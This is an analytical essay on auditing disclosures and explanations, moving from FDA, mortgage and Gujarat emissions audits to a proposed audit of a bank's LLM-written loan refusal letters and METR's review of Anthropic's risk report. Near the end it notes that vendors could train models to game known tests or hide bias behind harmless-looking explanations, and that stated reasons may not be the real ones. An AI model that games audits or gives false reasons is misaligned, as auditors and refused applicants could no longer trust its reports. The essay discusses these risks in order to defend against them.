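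The FDA may also want evidence that people choose the right medicine and take it properly. In 2005 and 2007 its advisers voted against letting Merck sell lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, without a prescription, because too many people in the company's studies had misjudged whether the drug suited them. A company whose label scores well on comprehension can still fail at this stage, so the process is harder to game than a leaflet test.

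### Testing mortgage forms

For mortgages, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote the disclosure forms and tested them itself. It revised its drafts after interviews with borrowers and lenders, then compared the new forms with the old ones in a study of more than 800 people. Participants with the new forms did about 29% better on questions about the loans. Lenders have had to use the new forms since 2015.

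Testing can also stop a bad disclosure. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission published an experiment on a proposed notice that would have told borrowers how much their mortgage broker earned. Many people who saw the notice chose the more expensive of two loans, apparently because the broker's fee distracted them from the total cost.

The lenders did not run these tests, so they could not bias the results. But a government test measures how well people understand a form in a quiet room, with nobody trying to sell them anything. During a real sale, a loan officer can hurry a borrower past the important page, or draw her attention to the monthly payment and away from the total cost, so she may misunderstand a form that did well in the study.

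### Making firms answer for understanding

Since July 2023, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", which includes helping customers understand what they are buying. Where appropriate, firms must test important communications before sending them and then monitor whether they work.

The duty has no pass mark like 16 readers out of 20. Each firm decides what to test and on whom, so a firm could question its most attentive customers, or ask people whether they felt well informed, even though that feeling was a poor guide to understanding in the trial of consent forms. The regulator can penalise a firm that breaks the duty, but customers cannot sue over it. Since firms use different tests, outsiders would struggle to tell from the results whether understanding has improved. The American auto lenders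 that examiners ordered in 2025 to validate their own reasons had similar freedom.

Under Lauren Willis's proposal for performance-based consumer law, independent testers would question a sample of a firm's real customers about the main costs and risks of what they had bought. If too few understood, the firm would face a penalty. To improve understanding, the firm could write to its customers however it liked, retrain its sales staff, or replace a complicated product with a simple one. Confusing people on purpose would hurt the firm's results, because the test would measure the effect of the sales pitch as well as the disclosure form.

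Firms would still look for ways round Willis's scheme. They could coach customers on the expected questions, though testers could counter this by changing the questions. They could also turn away people who seemed likely to fail, such as those with little education, which is harder to prevent. The standard would have to allow for customers who forget, and someone would have to pay for the interviews. The scheme remains largely a proposal, so there is no record yet of how firms respond to it.

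### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the checker compares | Who chooses and pays the checker | What follows a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | In principle, emissions with the legal limit | The plant | Rarely anything | 29% of readings falsely compliant |
| Gujarat, new rules | The auditor's reading with a second one | Chosen by lot, paid from a common fund | Lower pay for the auditor, penalties for the worst plants | About 5% falsely compliant |
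| San Diego's grades | The kitchen with a scoring sheet | The county, funded by permit fees | A lower grade, until a paid reinspection | 99.9% of restaurants with an A |
| US trial registry | The deadline with the results posted | Outsiders, at their own expense | Publicity, and fines that nobody had imposed by 2020 | 41% on time |
| European medicine leaflets | Readers' answers with the leaflet | The drug company | The regulator can withhold approval | Many leaflets still too complex |
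| Consumer Duty | Whatever the firm decides to test | The firm | Action by the regulator | No common measure |

The new rules in Gujarat and the American tests of non-prescription medicines are the most likely to have worked. In both, the checker compared the disclosure with outside evidence, which was a fresh sample of the smoke in Gujarat and what people did with the label in hand in the American tests. The regulator could also act on the result by cutting off a plant's electricity or keeping a drug off the shelves. Trial registries allowed a similar comparison, but there was hardly any enforcement. Nobody checked the inspectors in San Diego, although the rules there were enforced.

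Independence from the audited organisation seems to help, but these cases do not show that it is essential. Merck ran its own studies of lovastatin, and the results still counted against the company. The FDA had experts who could read the data critically, and Merck could not sell the drug over the counter without the agency's approval. A company has less reason to worry about its own test results when it can keep selling regardless of them.

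The table cannot rank these designs because their results measure different things, from punctuality to comprehension. Only the Gujarat reform had a randomised trial, which lasted two years. Famous examples also call for caution, since nobody re-examined the Los Angeles illness figures for 16 years. Gujarat's audits were unusually easy to check because a second team could sample the same chimney ten days later. Even there, Duflo and colleagues warned that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

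## How to audit explanations from AI systems

An auditor can rerun a model, so checking its decision can be even easier than taking a second sample from a chimney. The audit below tests a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications and write the refusal letters. Researchers have already used most of the audit's steps separately.

### Testing the stated reason

The auditor asks for a list of every refusal in the past few months and picks cases from it at random, because a bank could leave out awkward cases if it made the selection itself. For each case, the auditor collects the letter sent to the applicant, the application exactly as the model received it, and the model version and instructions in use that day.

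The auditor then turns each letter into a prediction. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" implies that a higher income would have improved the applicant's chances. The auditor must choose the size of the increase before running any tests, because a large enough increase would reverse almost any refusal. One reasonable choice is to raise the applicant's income to the average among people who barely passed. Some letters fail at this stage because they are too vague to yield a prediction. "Purchasing history", for example, does not identify which purchases counted against the applicant.

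Next, the model assesses each application again in three versions. One is unchanged, one has the higher income, and one has a comparable improvement in something the letter did not mention, such as time at the current address. Suppose the auditor does this for 200 refusals that the letters attributed to income:

| What the auditor changed | Refusals reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 8% |
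| Time at address, which the letters did not mention | 50 | 25% |
| Income, the stated reason | 60 | 30% |

Addressing the stated reason raises the approval rate by only 5 percentage points. An applicant who believed her letter and found better-paid work would have done little better than one who ignored it and stayed at the same address. The first row also shows that 16 applicants would have got the loan on a second try even though nothing about them had improved.

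The 5-point difference might also be luck. The auditor can check by comparing the results applicant by applicant, because the same totals in the table can come from very different individual results. If the 60 refusals reversed by income include all 50 reversed by time at address, then income alone reversed ten and time at address alone reversed none. Chance would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 500 audits. If only ten refusals are in both groups, then income alone reversed 50 and time at address alone reversed 40. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

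In the other 140 cases, the refusal stood even with a higher income. Some of those letters may still be true, because an applicant with two serious problems can fix one and still be refused, as at Bank A. The auditor can identify these cases by changing both at once. Those letters would be accurate but incomplete, since they omitted the warning that a higher income alone would not be enough.

The auditor should also test several factors the letters don't mention, including those the bank would least like to admit using. If changing the applicant's occupation reversed 120 of the 200 refusals, the letters would be omitting a major cause, even if income also mattered a lot.

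### Testing whether people can act on the letter

A reason can be true and still be useless to the applicant, so the audit needs to test the letters on readers, preferably people the bank has refused. The auditor shows 100 of them a refused application with the letter explaining the refusal, and shows another 100 the application with only the decision. Each reader suggests one change that the applicant could realistically make within a year, and the auditor enters it into the model. If the model approves 35 of the first group's changed applications and 20 of the second group's, the letters have helped readers find changes that lead to approval.

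To test whether readers can contest a decision, the auditor can put a mistake into some of the files. For instance, the bank's income figure might leave out rent from a lodger that the reader's fact sheet includes. The auditor then counts how many readers notice the mistake from the letter. Few would notice it if the letter gave only the reason "income insufficient", but many more might if it included the income figure.

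### How many letters to check

If 5% of a bank's explanations are false, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

An auditor who checks 59 refusal letters and finds no false reasons can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the letters contain one, provided the tests would have caught it. But the share could easily be 2%, which would mean 2,000 false letters at a bank that refuses 100,000 people.

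Those false letters may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 4% of refused applicants are self-employed, the model misreads their accounts, and half of their letters give a false reason, while all other letters are accurate. The bank can truthfully report that 98% of its explanations are accurate. A sample of 59 letters would include only two or three from self-employed applicants on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain no false letter. An auditor who drew five letters from the self-employed group alone would have a 97% chance of finding a false one. It is hard to know which groups to sample separately, but complaints, language, type of work and loan size are sensible places to start.

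In a case study of a fraud detection system, *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) measured the share of decisions whose explanations fell below a set quality threshold. The share was 23% overall but 62% for transactions above $10,000, and these larger transactions accounted for 78% of all substandard explanations. These figures imply that about 7% of explanations for smaller transactions were substandard.

The contrast is more useful than the score. Nearly a third of the quality score depends on whether SHAP and LIME agree, and LIME did barely better than chance on complex credit models, so disagreement may only mean that LIME is wrong. It is also hard to believe Pathak's claim that the score's steady rise made the audit failure predictable six months ahead, because the reported rise of 0.008 a week would add 0.42 in a year, more than the whole score of 0.23.

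### Making the reruns fair

An altered application can be so unrealistic that the auditor learns little from the model's answer. If the auditor raises the income on the form but leaves the old payslip attached, the model may refuse the loan because the documents conflict, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that income did not matter. Every document has to match, and the new applicant should resemble someone who might really apply. It helps to take the changed values from a real applicant with a similar file.

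Karvonen and colleagues screened their edits for two problems. Some edits changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which change had an effect. In other cases the behaviour was unstable, and even a trivial rewording might change the name of a story's hero from "Sarah" to "Anna". The researchers also relied only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the investigating model's written account of a cause, however convincing it was. An auditor who uses a language model to look for hidden reasons should do the same.

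Because a model's decisions can vary randomly between runs, the auditor should run each version of an application many times and compare the refusal rates. If a model refuses the same application in 24 of 30 runs, a single rerun will reverse a refusal one time in five even if the application is unchanged. Running three versions of each of 200 applications 30 times takes 18,000 runs.

Investigating each case would probably be inexpensive. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost roughly $1 to $2, and one with a cheaper investigating model cost less than a tenth of that. At $2 each, 200 cases would cost $400. Interviewing readers would cost far more, and so would the staff time needed to assemble old files.

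### What the auditor needs from the bank

The bank has to keep each application as the model received it, including attachments and the credit file as it stood that day, along with the model's version, instructions and settings. The records that Colorado's statute gives as examples would not be enough.

Keeping the model itself is harder when a bank rents it from a developer, who may withdraw old versions. The bank could negotiate access to each version for as long as applicants can dispute decisions made with it. Otherwise, it could let the auditor run the tests every month, while the version is still in use.

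Many decisions also pass through a chain of systems. One program reads the payslips, another fetches the credit file, a scoring model estimates the risk and a language model writes the letter. If the first program leaves out the rent the woman gets from her lodger, a rerun of the scoring model will confirm that low income caused her refusal, and her letter will pass the audit. To catch the error, the auditor has to start from the documents she sent and check what each system passed to the next.

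Where people make the decisions, the auditor can slip files altered to show a higher income into the normal work of several loan officers. This would show how officers generally respond to a higher income, but not why one of them refused a particular applicant. The bank's records would also show how often officers overrule the model. If they almost never do, testing the model covers most of what the auditor needs to check.

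An outside auditor needs to submit altered applications and see the results, but does not need a copy of the model. The auditor could run the tests on the bank's computers and take away only the totals, which would help protect applicants' privacy and the bank's trade secrets. But totals can still identify people in very small groups, which often need their own sample. The auditor also needs some independence from the bank, and Gujarat's random assignment and back-checks are the best-tested way to secure it.

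Banks and their vendors will learn what the auditor tests and could train a model to pass only those tests. A dishonest vendor could go further and hide a model's bias. Pathak cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built biased models that produced harmless-looking explanations when analyzed with SHAP. The auditor can publish the method but keep the cases and factors secret, change them every year, and use altered applications that look like ordinary ones.

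### Checking explanations against the law

Outsiders can do part of an audit without access to the model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the explanation for a welfare decision is consistent with the law. The researchers tested it on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translated the programme's rules into formal logic, and the researchers put the agency's explanation and the facts of the case into the same form. A solver program then looked for contradictions. If it found one, it identified the smallest set of conflicting statements and the legal provisions behind them.

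One study drew 50 cases from a state's public register of appeal decisions, covering income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Its checking system found breaches of the rules in explanations that seemed reasonable or complete to human readers. An explanation that contradicts the rules fails to justify the decision, although the decision itself may still be right.

All 50 cases were appeals, so they do not show how common such faults are in ordinary notices. The researchers also had to reconstruct the original explanations from the appeal documents. And a legally sound explanation can still be false. If an agency refused an applicant over a missing document but cited her income, the solver would find nothing wrong as long as the income figure supported a refusal. The method would work well as a cheap first check, before an auditor with access to the system tests whether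 the stated reason was the real one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A case from November 2026 shows what an outsider with internal data can correct. The case concerns a company's account of its own research, so nobody changed inputs and reran a model. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its AI models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

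The factor of two mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's report with a private version that METR read. The public version gave the estimate as "less than two", while the private one put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have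 been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with that indicator, but it hid how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra judged from METR's findings that the company had probably already crossed it.

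METR had much better access than most auditors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

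Anthropic still controlled the evidence. It could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that it relied on redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the main estimate. METR put the current pace at about twice the earlier one but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

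The number of redactions is a poor measure of an audit's quality, because reviewers who see less confidential material give a company less to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review from October, drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. That alone doesn't show that the review was more open than the November one.

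### Auditors under the White House accord

More developers will soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (called SpaceX in later reports).

On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to set up its own team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Missing the deadline carries no penalty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

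An auditor hired to monitor model safety would not normally read a bank's refusal letters, because the signatories mainly develop models or make chips, while banks and other deployers send the letters. The auditor might still test whether a model reports its reasons truthfully, because developers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to notice dangerous behaviour. Such tests could help a bank choose a model, but they would not show whether the letters it generated with its own instructions and data were accurate.

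Each company will also hire its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Binding rules could assign auditors by lot and pay them from a common fund. But if only a few firms can audit the largest models, each would expect to audit the same companies again, and a lottery would protect their independence less than it did in Gujarat.
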